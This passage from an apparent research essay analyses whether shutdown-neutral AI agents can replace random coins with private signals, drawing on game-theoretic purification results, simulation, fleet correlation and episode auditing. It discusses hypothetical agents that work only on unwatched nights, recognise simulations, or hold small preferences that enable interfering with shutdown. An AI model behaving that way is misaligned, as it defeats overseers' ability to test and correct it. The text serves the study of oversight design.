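Harsanyi's players have a strict reason for what they do, because the private amounts affect their payoffs. Other results use signals that may have nothing to do with payoffs. Radner and Rosenthal (1982), in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria*, prove that a finite game has a deterministic equilibrium if each player sees a private signal that is independent of everything the other players observe and of their payoffs, and that is "atomless", meaning that no single value has a positive probability. The kicker could, for example, watch a very precise clock and kick left if the fraction of a second is below one half. This reproduces his mixture exactly, not just in a limit, but he remains indifferent and so has no strict reason to follow the clock.

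Purification can fail when the players' signals are not independent. Radner and Rosenthal give an example with the same structure as the penalty kick in which one player's signal is never higher than the other's. Each signal then carries some information about the other, and no deterministic equilibrium exists. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (Aumann et al., 1983) proves a weaker result under weaker conditions. It shows that a player can replace any mixed strategy with a deterministic one without appreciably changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever strategies the other players use.

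Some game theorists avoid the puzzle by denying that a mixture describes anything the player does. In *Lecture 14*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) set out a version in which the kicker's mixture is the keeper's belief about him. The kicker simply picks a side, and the equilibrium consists of beliefs under which each action a player might take is optimal. They point out that this makes for weak predictions, because a kicker who always went left would fit the equilibrium as well as any other. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argues more generally that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal.

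Reny and Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combine deliberate randomizing with the opponent's uncertainty. Each player in their model assigns some private probability to the opponent learning the player's mixed strategy before moving. A player who fears this can strictly prefer to randomize.

| Result or reading | What the player has | Strict reason for the choice? | Match with the mixture |
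|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Small private changes in payoff | Almost always | In the limit |
| Radner and Rosenthal | A private signal, which may be irrelevant to payoffs | Not necessarily | Exact |
| Aumann and colleagues | Private information, under weaker conditions | Not necessarily | Approximate |
| Mixtures as beliefs | Nothing extra | No | None predicted |
| Reny and Robson | A private fear of being found out | Almost always, but sometimes for a mixture | In the limit |

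### A shutdown game with a private bonus

The calculation behind Harsanyi's theorem also works for an agent with a channel-ignoring objective, although the theorem doesn't directly cover this case because the shutdown button is not a player with payoffs of its own. Suppose that a press always follows work and never follows stopping, so α = 1 and β = 0. Successful work is worth N = 10 and a successful shutdown is worth S = 20. Without a private signal, the two actions tie at a press probability of 10/30, so the agent must work one third of the time.

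Now give working a private bonus of εt. The number t is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and the agent reads it before acting. At press probability p, working scores 10(1 − p) + εt and stopping scores 20p. The agent therefore works if t exceeds the cutoff

t* = (30p − 10)/ε.

A value of t above the cutoff comes up with probability (1 − t*)/2, which is the rate of working, x. Since a press follows work and nothing else, p equals x. Substituting x for p gives x = (1 − (30x − 10)/ε)/2, and solving for x gives

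x = (10 + ε)/(30 + 2ε).

| Size of the bonus (ε) | Works if t exceeds | Rate of working | Rate if t lies between 0 and 1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.355 |
| 0.1 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.336 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The agent is now deterministic. With ε at 1, it works whenever t is above 0.3125 and stops whenever t is below. The press probability is 0.344, so stopping scores 6.88 and working scores 6.56 plus the bonus, and the two tie only at the cutoff itself. As the bonus shrinks, the rate of working approaches one third, the same odds that the agent would otherwise have needed a coin for. The last column shows that a bonus that always favors working leads to the same limit. (The cutoff also approaches one third in this example, but that is a coincidence.)

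For other press rates the formula becomes

x = (ε + N − (N + S)β)/(2ε + (N + S)(α − β)),

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.8, β = 0.1 and both payoffs at 10, the limit is 8/14, or 57%, which again agrees with the mixture that the objective requires.

### The argument for replacing the coin

A designer who saw this result could argue for a deterministic agent as follows:

1. Small private noise of the right kind is available.
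2. It does the same job for the agent as for a player in a game, who has an opponent to keep uncertain.
3. The agent may score its actions with the press rate averaged over all signals, even though it has already read its own.
4. An agent that works and stops at the same rates as the randomizing agent is equally safe.
5. What is true of a single choice is also true of a long series of choices.

If all of this were right, the designer could remove the coin and lose nothing.

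### Finding suitable noise

Purification with a small disturbance fails if the signal t is too coarse. Suppose t can only be 1 or −1, with equal odds. A deterministic agent can then work never, half the time or always. If it works only on the nights when t is 1, the press probability is one half, so on those nights working scores 5 + ε and stopping scores 10. The agent would rather stop on those nights too, unless the bonus ε is at least 5, which is half the value of successful work and too large to count as a small disturbance.

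Every signal in a computer has finitely many values, so this difficulty never vanishes completely. With 1,024 evenly spaced values of t and ε at 0.1, no deterministic policy is exactly a fixed point. If the agent works on the 342 highest values, working is also better on some of the others, and if it works on the 343 highest, stopping is better on some of those. But in the better of the two cases, the agent is never more than about 0.014 short of its best score of around 6.7, whatever the signal. This shortfall is negligible in practice, and a finer signal makes it smaller still.

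A more practical problem is that the signal can change. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a manager whose decisions depend on what he had for breakfast. A change in his diet, or in the price of eggs, would then change how often he takes each action. In the shutdown game, suppose the developers calculate a cutoff of 0.331 for a bonus with ε at 0.1, and a change in the agent's environment later confines t to between 0 and 1. The agent would then work on 67% of nights instead of 33%. Recomputing the cutoff would bring this back to about 34%, but somebody, or some part of the agent, would have to detect the change first. A fair coin's odds don't depend on such conditions.

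Osborne and Rubinstein also object that anyone who explains a mixture by hidden signals should specify the signals and show that they are rich enough, which economists rarely do. For an agent that people build, this demand is fair and easy to meet, because the designers can choose the signal.

The bonus would have to be small compared with the margins by which tampering loses. In the four-action paperclip game, making ten paperclips and shutting down at once both score 5, and destroying the button scores 4.5. If every action had a private bonus between −ε and ε, destroying the button would win on some nights as soon as ε exceeded 0.25. Harsanyi's disturbances apply to all actions, including harmful ones. A rare odd action doesn't matter in an ordinary game, but here it could leave the overseers without a working button. Limiting the bonus to making paperclips and shutting down avoids the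 problem.

The signal must also be unrelated to whatever else determines the press. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, requires this of any randomizing device. If a traveler's coin were correlated with flight delays, she could use it to forecast when the risky connection would work out and take it only then. The safest source of a signal that is fine-grained, stable and unrelated to the overseers is a random number generator, which the randomizing agent already has.

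### Who has to be uncertain

In the penalty kick, purification works because the keeper can't see the kicker's ankle. If he could, he would know the kicker's choice in advance and save every shot, so the kicker would do better to toss a coin at the last moment. The signal has to be private because the keeper must choose before he knows where the ball will go.

The overseers in the shutdown game see whether the agent worked before they decide whether to press. If the agent published t every evening, their presses would still depend only on whether it worked, so the agent's rule would still be a solution. Only the agent needs to be uncertain about itself, and it has to use a press probability of about one third in its calculation.

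This removes the mechanism that keeps the odds right in a game. When the kicker starts shooting left more often, the keeper dives left more often, and left becomes a worse choice. A shutdown agent that works too often faces no such correction. If it worked on 60% of nights, the overseers would press on 60% of nights, and its true utility would still be 0 every night, apart from the bonus. The rate returns to one third only because the agent's assumed press probability must match its own policy. A private bonus gives the agent a strict reason for its choice on either side of the cutoff, but the cutoff comes from that requirement, not from an opponent.

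A shutdown problem can contain a real opponent. Overseers might have to decide at noon whether to schedule a button press for midnight, using a prediction of what the agent will do. A private signal would then make the agent harder to predict, just as the state of the kicker's ankle makes the kick harder for the goalkeeper to predict. Reny and Robson's account would also apply, since an agent that expected its overseers to discover its policy might have a strict reason to randomize. But concealment helps a player by stopping the opponent from responding effectively, and designers of a corrigible agent want its overseers to be able to respond. The closer the problem comes to a real game, the less attractive the private signal looks.

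### What the agent does with its own signal

The keeper's average behavior is an accurate guide for the kicker however the kicker's own ankle feels, because Harsanyi requires the two players' private amounts to be independent. The kicker therefore can't learn anything from his ankle about where the keeper will dive.

In the shutdown game, the signal t determines the agent's action, and the action determines whether the button is pressed. An agent that used this knowledge would want to switch actions whichever side of the cutoff the signal fell on, just as an agent that chose by coin flip would after seeing the coin land. For example, with ε at 0.1 and t at 0.8, the agent's rule is to work, but it would value working at 0.08 and stopping at 20.

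An agent that insists on using its signal has to randomize again. Each value of the signal t gives it a separate two-action game, in which the actions tie at a press probability of (10 + εt)/30. The agent must work with exactly that probability, which lies between 0.330 and 0.337 when ε is 0.1 and averages one third over all signals. Its choice for a given signal would be deterministic only if the bonus εt were above 20, so that it would work even if a press were certain, or below −10, so that it would stop even if no press could come. Even with ε at 100, which makes the bonus far more important than the task, the agent would still have to randomize for 15% of signals.

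Taylor and Olah's definition allows the averaging when the agent compares whole policies, since a policy is a rule for all values of t. The designers can therefore stipulate that the agent ignores what its own signal implies about the press. But they must do the same for an agent with a coin, so purification doesn't remove the need for this stipulation.

Zollman gives a human example in which a signal read in advance cannot replace a coin flip. A traveler must choose between a fast trip with a risky connection and a slow, safe one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%, and she judges each option by its worst expected utility within that range. Suppose the fast trip is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one. The slow trip is worth 0.2 if the fast one would have worked out and 0.6 if it wouldn't, because then she can congratulate herself on her choice. The worst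 expected utility is 0.30 for the fast trip and 0.28 for the slow one, but 0.39 for letting a fair coin decide, because a higher chance of delay makes the fast trip worth less and the slow trip worth more. Once she knows how the coin landed, she loses this benefit and is back to 0.30 or 0.28. A rule such as "fast on even dates" never gives her the benefit, because she already knows the date.

### Whether matching the rates is enough

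Suppose the overseers watch on half of all nights and press the button only when they see the agent working. Working then leads to a press half the time. If work is worth 10 and a successful shutdown 30, the two actions are equally good when the probability of a press is one quarter, so the agent must work on half of all nights to keep it there. If the agent flips a coin to decide, it works on half of the watched nights and half of the unwatched ones, and the overseers press on a quarter of all nights. If a deterministic agent worked on exactly the unwatched nights, it would work just as often, but the overseers would never press the button.

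That agent is not a solution under Taylor and Olah's rule, because with no presses it would score higher by always working. It passes only if the designers take the rate of working as their target and ignore how the objective produced it. If a strategy includes the considerations that make it optimal, as in Rubinstein's view, two agents with equal rates can have different strategies, and the difference will matter as soon as their circumstances change.

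In the result by Aumann and colleagues, the deterministic strategy leaves everyone's expected payoff nearly unchanged. This would reassure an overseer whose interests were fully described by the model's payoffs. But people want a shutdown button because they suspect that the payoffs they wrote down are wrong, and two strategies with equal payoffs in the model may do very different amounts of damage in the real world.

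*The Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem and purification in atomless finite-action games* (Khan, Rath and Sun, 2006) explains an older theorem, proved by Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1951, that a deterministic strategy can match a mixed one on several averages at once. The theorem requires a finite number of atomless measures, which here could be the distributions of situations on watched nights, on unwatched nights, on nights with large accounts and so on. Designers could therefore ask for a deterministic rule that works half the time in each category, which would rule out an agent that waits until nobody is looking. But they would have to write a finite list of categories, whereas an independent coin matches the rates in every category, including those nobody thought of. A coin also gives separate copies of an agent separate results, while copies that read the same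 signal would all act the same way.

For agents trained with DReST, matching the rates can defeat the purpose of randomizing. Their random choices are supposed to express a lack of preference, but Harsanyi's method gives the player a strict preference on almost every occasion. Suppose an agent gets a private bonus of εt for a late shutdown, with t again between −1 and 1. It chooses a late shutdown whenever t is positive, which is half the time, and so gets a perfect neutrality score of 1 bit. But if ε is 0.1 and t is 0.8, it would give up anything worth less than 0.08 to be shut down late instead of early. This violates the Neutrality principle, under which an agent gives up nothing to influence when it stops. The agent would never give up more than the bonus is worth, but some ways of interfering with shutdown might require it to give up even less.

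Using a signal that doesn't affect payoffs avoids the strict preference, but whether the agent then lacks a preference depends on what counts as the same situation. Cullen and colleagues' check for option order suggests holding the signal fixed. The agent would then choose the same shutdown time every time, which counts as a preference under Thornley and colleagues' definition.

### Choices that come in a series

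*A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) contains the most general positive result for problems with several steps. It covers games that move between finitely many states, where the players' actions influence the next state, and considers only equilibria in which each player's behavior depends only on the current state. In almost all such games, every equilibrium of this kind is a limit of equilibria in games where each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly and privately at each decision. Doraszelski and Escobar can adapt Harsanyi's method because the choice in each state is like a one-shot game when the value of future play is held fixed.

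Purification can fail when behavior depends on parts of the past that no longer affect anyone's payoffs. Doraszelski and Escobar mention an example that V. Bhaskar published in 1998. People live for two periods, with two units of food when young and none when old. Each young person can give one unit to the current old person, and knows only whether the previous young person gave. Randomizing can sustain the giving. A young person always gives if the previous one did, and otherwise gives with a probability that leaves the previous one indifferent between giving and keeping.

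Replacing the coin with small private differences in generosity destroys this arrangement. The next generation will see whether a young person gave, but not what that person saw beforehand, so the young person's reasons for giving don't depend on what they saw. Someone who is exactly indifferent can still behave differently depending on what they saw, but someone with even a slight preference will do the same thing regardless, and then nobody has a reason to give in order to receive.

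Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found a similar failure in a well-known game where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting in any one round, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki had described mixed equilibria in which each player's probability of cooperating depends only on what happened in the previous round. Bhaskar and colleagues added a private payoff disturbance in every round, independent across players and rounds. For almost all distributions of the disturbance, none of these equilibria is a limit of equilibria in which players still remember only one round.

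An earlier version of the paper, by Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2004), gives a sharper condition for the class of equilibria it covers. Strategies with finite memory can purify such an equilibrium only if both players use the same odds as each other after every history, and most of these equilibria don't meet that condition. With unlimited memory, every equilibrium that gives all actions a positive probability can be purified. So a deterministic replacement may exist, but it may have to remember every round since the game began, while the original randomized strategy needed to remember only the last one.

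Purification may still work in the ten-step paperclip game. That game has one agent, whose odds need to depend only on the number of paperclips so far and the state of the button, both of which affect payoffs. Doraszelski and Escobar's result is more encouraging here, although it concerns players who correctly account for the effects of their actions, which Taylor and Olah's agent, by design, does not. The failures are more relevant to agents that interact repeatedly with people or with one another and adjust their odds to past events. For example, an agent might become more or less likely to stop depending on how its overseers last behaved.

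Another complication arises when a player moves more than once. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, attach the private disturbances to a game's final outcomes, so they affect all of a player's moves. In the centipede game, two players take turns either ending the game or letting it continue. Reasoning backward from the last move implies that the first player should end the game immediately. If that player continues instead, the move is evidence of unusual private payoffs, so even if the disturbances are tiny, the second player can't be confident that the first will end the game at the next opportunity. A shutdown agent that relied on one private signal for a whole episode would likewise reveal something about that signal with its first action, and overseers might press or hold back in response. The press rates would then no longer depend only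 on what the agent does at each step.

The designers also have to decide how often the agent reads a new signal. The absent-minded driver needs a fresh draw at each exit. Instead of a coin, he could use the last digits on a passing car's license plate, as long as he looked at a different car each time. He could not use the day of the week, which would usually be the same at every exit. Icard (2021) argues in *Why Be Random?* that a random device provably helps an agent with finite memory, even one that is otherwise ideal. A deterministic agent can do without the device only if its surroundings supply enough fresh variation or it has enough memory to produce its own.

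### Committing to the rule first

The best defense of the deterministic agent is that it should commit to its rule before it reads any signal, while a press probability of one third is still accurate. It chooses "work if t is above 0.331", reads t, and applies the rule without reconsidering.

This answers the objection about the agent's knowledge of its own signal, and it also lets overseers check the resulting agent's choices. The signal doesn't have to stay private, so there is no reason to keep it out of the log. Suppose the agent worked last night and the log contains t = 0.52. The overseers can run the same program on that number and check that the result is "work". If the agent had stopped at t = 0.52, they would know that something had gone wrong. With an unrecorded coin, the agent could either work or stop on any night, and no rerun could show which it should have done.

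But the agent with a coin can make the same commitment. Overseers can also replay its decisions just as well if its coin is a random number generator and someone records the seed. Such an agent is already a deterministic program whose action depends on a small signal. That signal is better than most natural ones because the weather, the overseers' schedule and the size of the accounts don't affect it. The benefit of replay comes from recording the source of the variation, which designers can do without giving the agent a private bonus or a preference for particular actions.

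A private bonus gives the agent a strict reason to follow the rule. At t = 0.52 and ε = 0.1, working beats stopping by about 0.02, as long as the agent sticks to the averaged press probability. That margin could make the intended behavior slightly easier to train or check than it would be with an exact tie. But the designers would have to keep the bonus from affecting anything else the agent does.

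Purification is more useful for explaining agents that already appear to randomize. Harsanyi wanted to show why mixed equilibria could describe people who make no effort to randomize, and the same explanation can apply to a machine, even one without a separate signal. An agent might estimate the press probability from its own record and work whenever the estimate is at most one third. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 20, it works on the first night, when it has no record, and the overseers press. Its estimate is now 1, so it stops on the second and third nights, which lowers the estimate to one half and then to one third. It works again on the fourth night and every third night after that, which is exactly the rate the objective requires, without using a coin or noise.

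An overseer who sees only the total would find that the agent works a third of the time, and might wrongly conclude that it has a random number generator and a solver for fixed points. To distinguish such a rule from randomization, the overseer would need more information, such as the order of the nights or the agent's record. The purification theorem is a good reason to look for a hidden cause before calling an agent random, but it gives designers little reason to replace a random number generator whose seed they can record.

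## What an overseer can predict

Suppose the accounting agent's overseers know that it tosses a fair coin every night to decide whether to finish the accounts or switch itself off. However many past nights they study, their guess about tonight has only an even chance of being right. But they can predict that over 1,000 nights it will switch itself off about 500 times, with a 95% chance that the total is between 469 and 531. They also know that it will never do anything other than these two things.

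An overseer might want to predict the agent's next act, the frequency of each act over many episodes, or the set of acts that can occur at all. If the overseer knows that the agent chooses between two acts with 50–50 odds, it can predict the frequencies and the set precisely, but it can guess the next act no better than chance. Less even odds make the next act easier to guess. The lowest neutrality score among Cullen and colleagues' DReST-trained language models was 0.648 bits. If the odds were the same in every task, that score would mean a split of about 17–83, and someone who always guessed the more likely shutdown time would be right five times in six.

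For safety, the set of possible acts often matters most. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can prove that it won't take at least one of the available decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. They point out that weak predictability is an important safety guarantee if the excluded decisions are the unsafe ones. Their definitions concern agents that maximize expected utility, but the idea also applies to agents that randomize. Overseers who know the accounting agent's design can be sure that it won't delete the ledger, even though they can't tell whether it will work tonight.

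A deterministic agent can be harder to predict than this. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system has learned the effects of two treatments and always picks the better one. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different causal models fit all the earlier data. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%, while in the other the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't rule out either treatment.

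### A thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the accounting agent, one for each branch. If every copy tosses its own coin, about 500 stop each night. If the copies are deterministic and all read the same hidden signal, either all of them stop or none do. Each copy stops half the time in both cases, so an overseer couldn't tell the cases apart using records from a single branch.

| How the copies decide | Chance that a given copy stops | Copies that stop in one night (95% range) |
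|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 50% | 469 to 531 |
| Each tosses a coin, but a shared signal sets the odds of stopping to 45% or 55% | 50% | 419 to 481, or 519 to 581 |
| A shared signal decides | 50% | 0 or 1,000 |

In the middle row, the shared signal shifts the odds by only five percentage points, but the total still falls outside the range for independent coins on 88% of nights.

Replacing the coins with a shared signal makes every copy predictable to anyone who knows the signal. For everyone else, each copy is as hard to predict as before, and the fleet as a whole is far less predictable. However, they can now observe one copy and predict what the other 999 will do, whereas with independent coins, observing one copy doesn't help them predict the others.

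The better arrangement depends on the work. If people have to finish whatever the agents leave undone, independent coins are better, because the company can hire enough staff for about 530 branches and will rarely need more. With a shared signal, it would need staff for all 1,000 branches, and they would be idle on half of all nights. But if five agents must each complete one stage of a single job, the job gets finished only one time in 32 with independent coins, compared with half the time with a shared signal.

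Giving each copy of an agent a random number generator doesn't guarantee that their choices will be independent. Cloud providers can start programs quickly by cloning a saved snapshot of a running machine. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf et al., 2021) reports that restoring a snapshot can take as little as 4 milliseconds, while an ordinary start often takes up to a minute. But the clones inherit the state of any random number generator in the snapshot, so a thousand agents restored this way could all get the same result from a "random" coin toss. Fresh randomness in the operating system doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because many programs have their own generator, which keeps running from the old state. The paper describes ways for a program to detect that it is a clone and choose a new seed.

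Engineers want copies to differ so that they don't all act at once. When a server is overloaded, its clients wait and try again. If they all wait the same amount of time, they overload it again, so engineers add a small random delay to each client's wait.

### When an outsider can choose the signal

A shared signal is more dangerous if somebody outside the company can set it. Suppose every copy stops if the last invoice before midnight is for an odd number of dollars. A fraudster who wants the accounts left open can send an invoice for $101 at 11:59, and all 1,000 copies stop. An overseer would not see this risk in years of records showing an even split between working and stopping. If each copy flipped its own coin instead, the fraudster could expect only about half of them to stop.

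The designers could scramble the invoice total with a secret key so that outsiders can't tell which totals cause a stop. They would also have to mix in the date, because otherwise a fraudster who had once seen $101 cause a stop could send the same invoice again. A function that scrambles the total and the date with a secret key is more or less a random number generator.

A language model can have a signal of this kind that nobody designed. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most probable next token, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together as a batch, and that the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. This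 slightly changes the rounding, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. The model's answer to one user can therefore depend on how many others are using the server.

An outsider could change the batch by sending more requests, but steering the model toward a particular answer this way would probably be hard. With software that removes the effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the software slows down every request, and *LLM-42* (2026) reports that operators mostly limit deterministic processing to debugging and verification. Designers who replace a coin with a "deterministic" model may therefore still get some variation, from a source they didn't choose or record.

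### Simulating an agent that randomizes

An overseer with a copy of the agent could run it in a test environment before letting it act. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game in which Bob sends a robot to act for him. Alice can give up a fixed amount of her payoff to simulate the robot before she chooses. She then learns the robot's mixed strategy, but not which action it will draw.

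Suppose Alice plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob's robot and can simulate it first. If the robot plays each action with probability one third, simulating it doesn't help her predict its move. If Bob instead picks at random from three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, she can simulate the one he picked and learn its move. Each action is equally likely in both cases, but Alice can predict the move only if Bob makes the random choice before she simulates.

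The main example is a trust game. Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000, and if it defects, Bob takes all her money. If Alice can't simulate the robot, Bob would send one that defects, so she walks away and neither makes anything.

Suppose Alice can now pay $2,000 for a simulation that shows her the robot's odds of cooperating. If Bob's robot always cooperated, he could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and she would still lend. He could lower the rate to 85%, where she only just recovers the cost of the simulation. But once she has paid, that cost no longer affects her decision, so she would lend to any robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time. Bob therefore lowers the rate to about 83%, where lending gains her nothing on average, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation. Without it, Bob would send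 a robot that always defects, so she doesn't lend, as before.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the simulated player sees the other's choice before acting, simulation that reveals only the odds creates no equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem assumes that the simulated player never picks a response when another would be better for both. An overseer who must decide whether to deploy an agent before it acts is in a position similar to Alice's. But the argument depends on Bob lowering the odds for his own benefit. It therefore applies to an agent that comes from a vendor with different interests or that can choose its own odds, and is less of a worry if the developers and overseers want the same thing.

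They also find three kinds of game in which this weaker simulation still helps:

- **Partial trust.** Alice has the further option of lending in a safer way that earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her $25,000 if it defects. The robot can't tell which option she chose. If Bob lowers the cooperation rate below about 88%, she switches to the safer option and he earns less, so he stops there.
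- **Trust combined with coordination.** The players must first settle on the same project, and they prefer different ones. Simulation lets Alice find out which project Bob's robot will choose. This helps if Bob also has enough to lose from a failed deal.
- **Privacy.** Bob keeps his profits in an account with a randomly generated password. A simulation that revealed the password would let Alice steal the money, so Bob would refuse to work with her. One that reveals only how the robot generates passwords doesn't have this effect.

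Partial trust helps both players, but Alice still sometimes loses her money, even though she knows the odds precisely. The better robot that Bob sends steals about 12% of the time. In 8% of cases, he has to send one that always defects, because otherwise Alice would have no reason to keep simulating.

If Alice had the robot's seed and could reproduce everything else that affects the robot, her simulation would show its exact act. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) prove that, in a broad class of trust games, this stronger kind of simulation allows an outcome that is better for both players if simulating lowers the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount. With the payoffs above, Bob defects only 2% of the time in this outcome, while Alice simulates 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking.

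| What Alice can learn for $2,000 | Alice's average gain | Bob's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's odds | $0 | $0 |
| The robot's odds, with partial trust as an option | $3,400 | $17,200 |
| The robot's exact act | $17,600 | $20,000 |

The gains in the last two rows aren't guaranteed. Alice may still expect theft and walk away, and then neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

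Someone who shouldn't have the seed can also use it to do harm, as the password example shows. The 2023 results assume that the agent Alice simulates is the one she later deals with, and that it can't tell a simulation from a real interaction. For a capable agent, the second assumption is more doubtful than the first. If the agent recognizes a simulation, Alice can use its seed to predict only how it behaves in simulations.

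Simulation can also help an overseer find out which acts are possible. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a test in which a developer simulates an agent several times and deploys it only if it never misbehaves. If the agent misbehaves with a fixed probability on each run, its chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. But a deterministic agent that reads a signal does the same thing on every run if the signal stays the same, so the tester has to know about the signal and vary it.

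Agents that simulate one another may benefit from sharing a random seed. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that such programs can sustain more cooperative outcomes if they can all access the same random sequence. Designers would have to weigh this benefit against the risk that shared randomness makes the fleet more erratic.

### Planning around unrequested stops

An agent that stops partway through moving a database could do more damage than one that never started. How often an agent stops partway depends on when it randomizes. In the ten-step paperclip game, the agent that randomizes once at the start either shuts down immediately or continues until it finishes or someone presses the button. The agent that randomizes again before each paperclip shuts down without being asked after making one to seven paperclips in about 54% of episodes.

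If the agent made its random choice once, before starting work, it would therefore avoid many of the worst interruptions. It could also announce the result so that people could make other arrangements. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) surveys similar planning methods, in which a robot chooses its first few actions so that an observer can predict the rest. But under Taylor and Olah's rule, the announcement must not change how often the overseers press the button, because the agent's odds depend on that. The problem should be smaller for a POST agent, since it is supposed to choose at random only between options that each fix the time of shutdown.

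People may also plan badly because they don't notice the randomness. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, showed participants 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labeled positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new reviews. Two of the 20 reviews appeared twice so that participants could notice inconsistent labels. Some participants saw a version of the program with random noise in its scoring. They predicted its labels significantly less well than participants who saw the version without noise, but felt just as able to predict them.

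The finding suggests that overseers should be told the odds instead of having to learn them from experience, although only 25 people saw each noisy version, and an agent that switches itself off is easier to notice than a wrong label. One person in an earlier survey by Schuff and colleagues wouldn't trust a system that behaved randomly "unless it was 'controlled random.'"

### Why random inspection is different

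Sometimes the purpose of randomizing is to be unpredictable. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) studies an inspector who can't check everything and faces someone with a reason to break the rules, as in arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Suppose a train ticket costs $3 and the fine for traveling without one is $100. If inspectors check a random 5% of trips, cheating costs $5 on average, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If they published a list of the trips they would check, passengers would need to buy tickets only for those.

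The inspectors can safely publish the 5%, and doing so may help them. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes security strategies that must be random and announced, because the announcement pushes the adversary toward a particular response. In the model in *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), an attacker can learn from surveillance how often guards patrol each place, but must plan the attack before knowing where they will be that day. So the guards can publish the frequency and the set of possible patrols, as long as they keep the next patrol secret.

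Randomizing helps only if the next act stays secret. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) considers a defender who can monitor only some of the links in a computer network and chooses them at random. The attacker has to respond to the odds of each choice. If the attacker could see the actual choice before acting, randomizing would do no better than the best fixed choice.

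Inspectors hide their next move from people who would use the knowledge to break the rules. An agent meant to be transparent to its overseers has no such reason to hide its next move, because they would use the knowledge to prepare for a stop or to correct the agent in time. Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a plan as the inverse of making it predictable. In their account, a cooperative robot leaves its observer with as few possible plans as it can, while an adversarial robot leaves as many as it can. A corrigible agent should act like the cooperative robot, and if it gained anything by surprising its overseers, that would be a reason for concern.

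Overseers have good reason to inspect at random, so that an agent doesn't know which nights they will be watching. An agent that has to deal with hostile outsiders also has reason to randomize. For example, a robot that guards a warehouse should vary its route so that burglars can't predict it. The route doesn't need to be unpredictable to the robot's overseers, who can hold the random seed and work out each night's route before the robot sets off.

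## Auditing a distribution over many episodes

An overseer without the seed can't predict the accounting agent's next coin toss, but can test whether its behavior over many nights fits what the developer declared. The developer might declare that the agent finishes the accounts on half of all nights, switches itself off on the other half, and never does anything else, with each night's choice independent of everything before it. These claims can fail separately. An agent that strictly alternates has the right frequency, but its choices aren't independent. An agent that tosses a fair coin on almost every night but once deletes the ledger has the wrong support, meaning that it takes an action outside the declared set.

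Some designs need a more precise test than others. A POST agent may have moderately lopsided odds, so a rough estimate is enough. In the ten-step paperclip game, Taylor and Olah's rule requires a probability of exactly 5/9, and reliably telling 5/9 from one half takes about 2,400 episodes.

### How many episodes

Let n be the number of independent episodes and ε the error the overseer can tolerate in the estimated frequency. Hoeffding's bound states that

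P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To derive this bound, let X be 1 if the agent stops and 0 if it works, and let p be the true rate of stopping. For any positive λ, the expected value of e^(λ(X − p)) is at most e^(λ²/8). Because the episodes are independent, these expected values multiply, so the chance that the observed rate exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(nλ²/8 − nλε). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Doubling it also covers the chance that the observed rate falls below p by ε or more.

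For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 40/(2 × 0.05²), or 738 episodes. The usual normal approximation gives about 385, but Hoeffding's figure is guaranteed to be enough for any true rate.

If a rare act has probability r in each episode, the chance of never seeing it in n episodes is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, so an overseer who sees no such act in n episodes can conclude with 95% confidence that the act's rate is below about 3/n.

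| What the overseer wants to establish | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| The frequency of stopping, to within 10 points | 185 |
| The same, to within 5 points | 738 |
| The same, to within 1 point | 18,445 |
| An act happens in fewer than 1 in 100 episodes | 299, with no occurrence |
| An act happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes | 29,956, with no occurrence |

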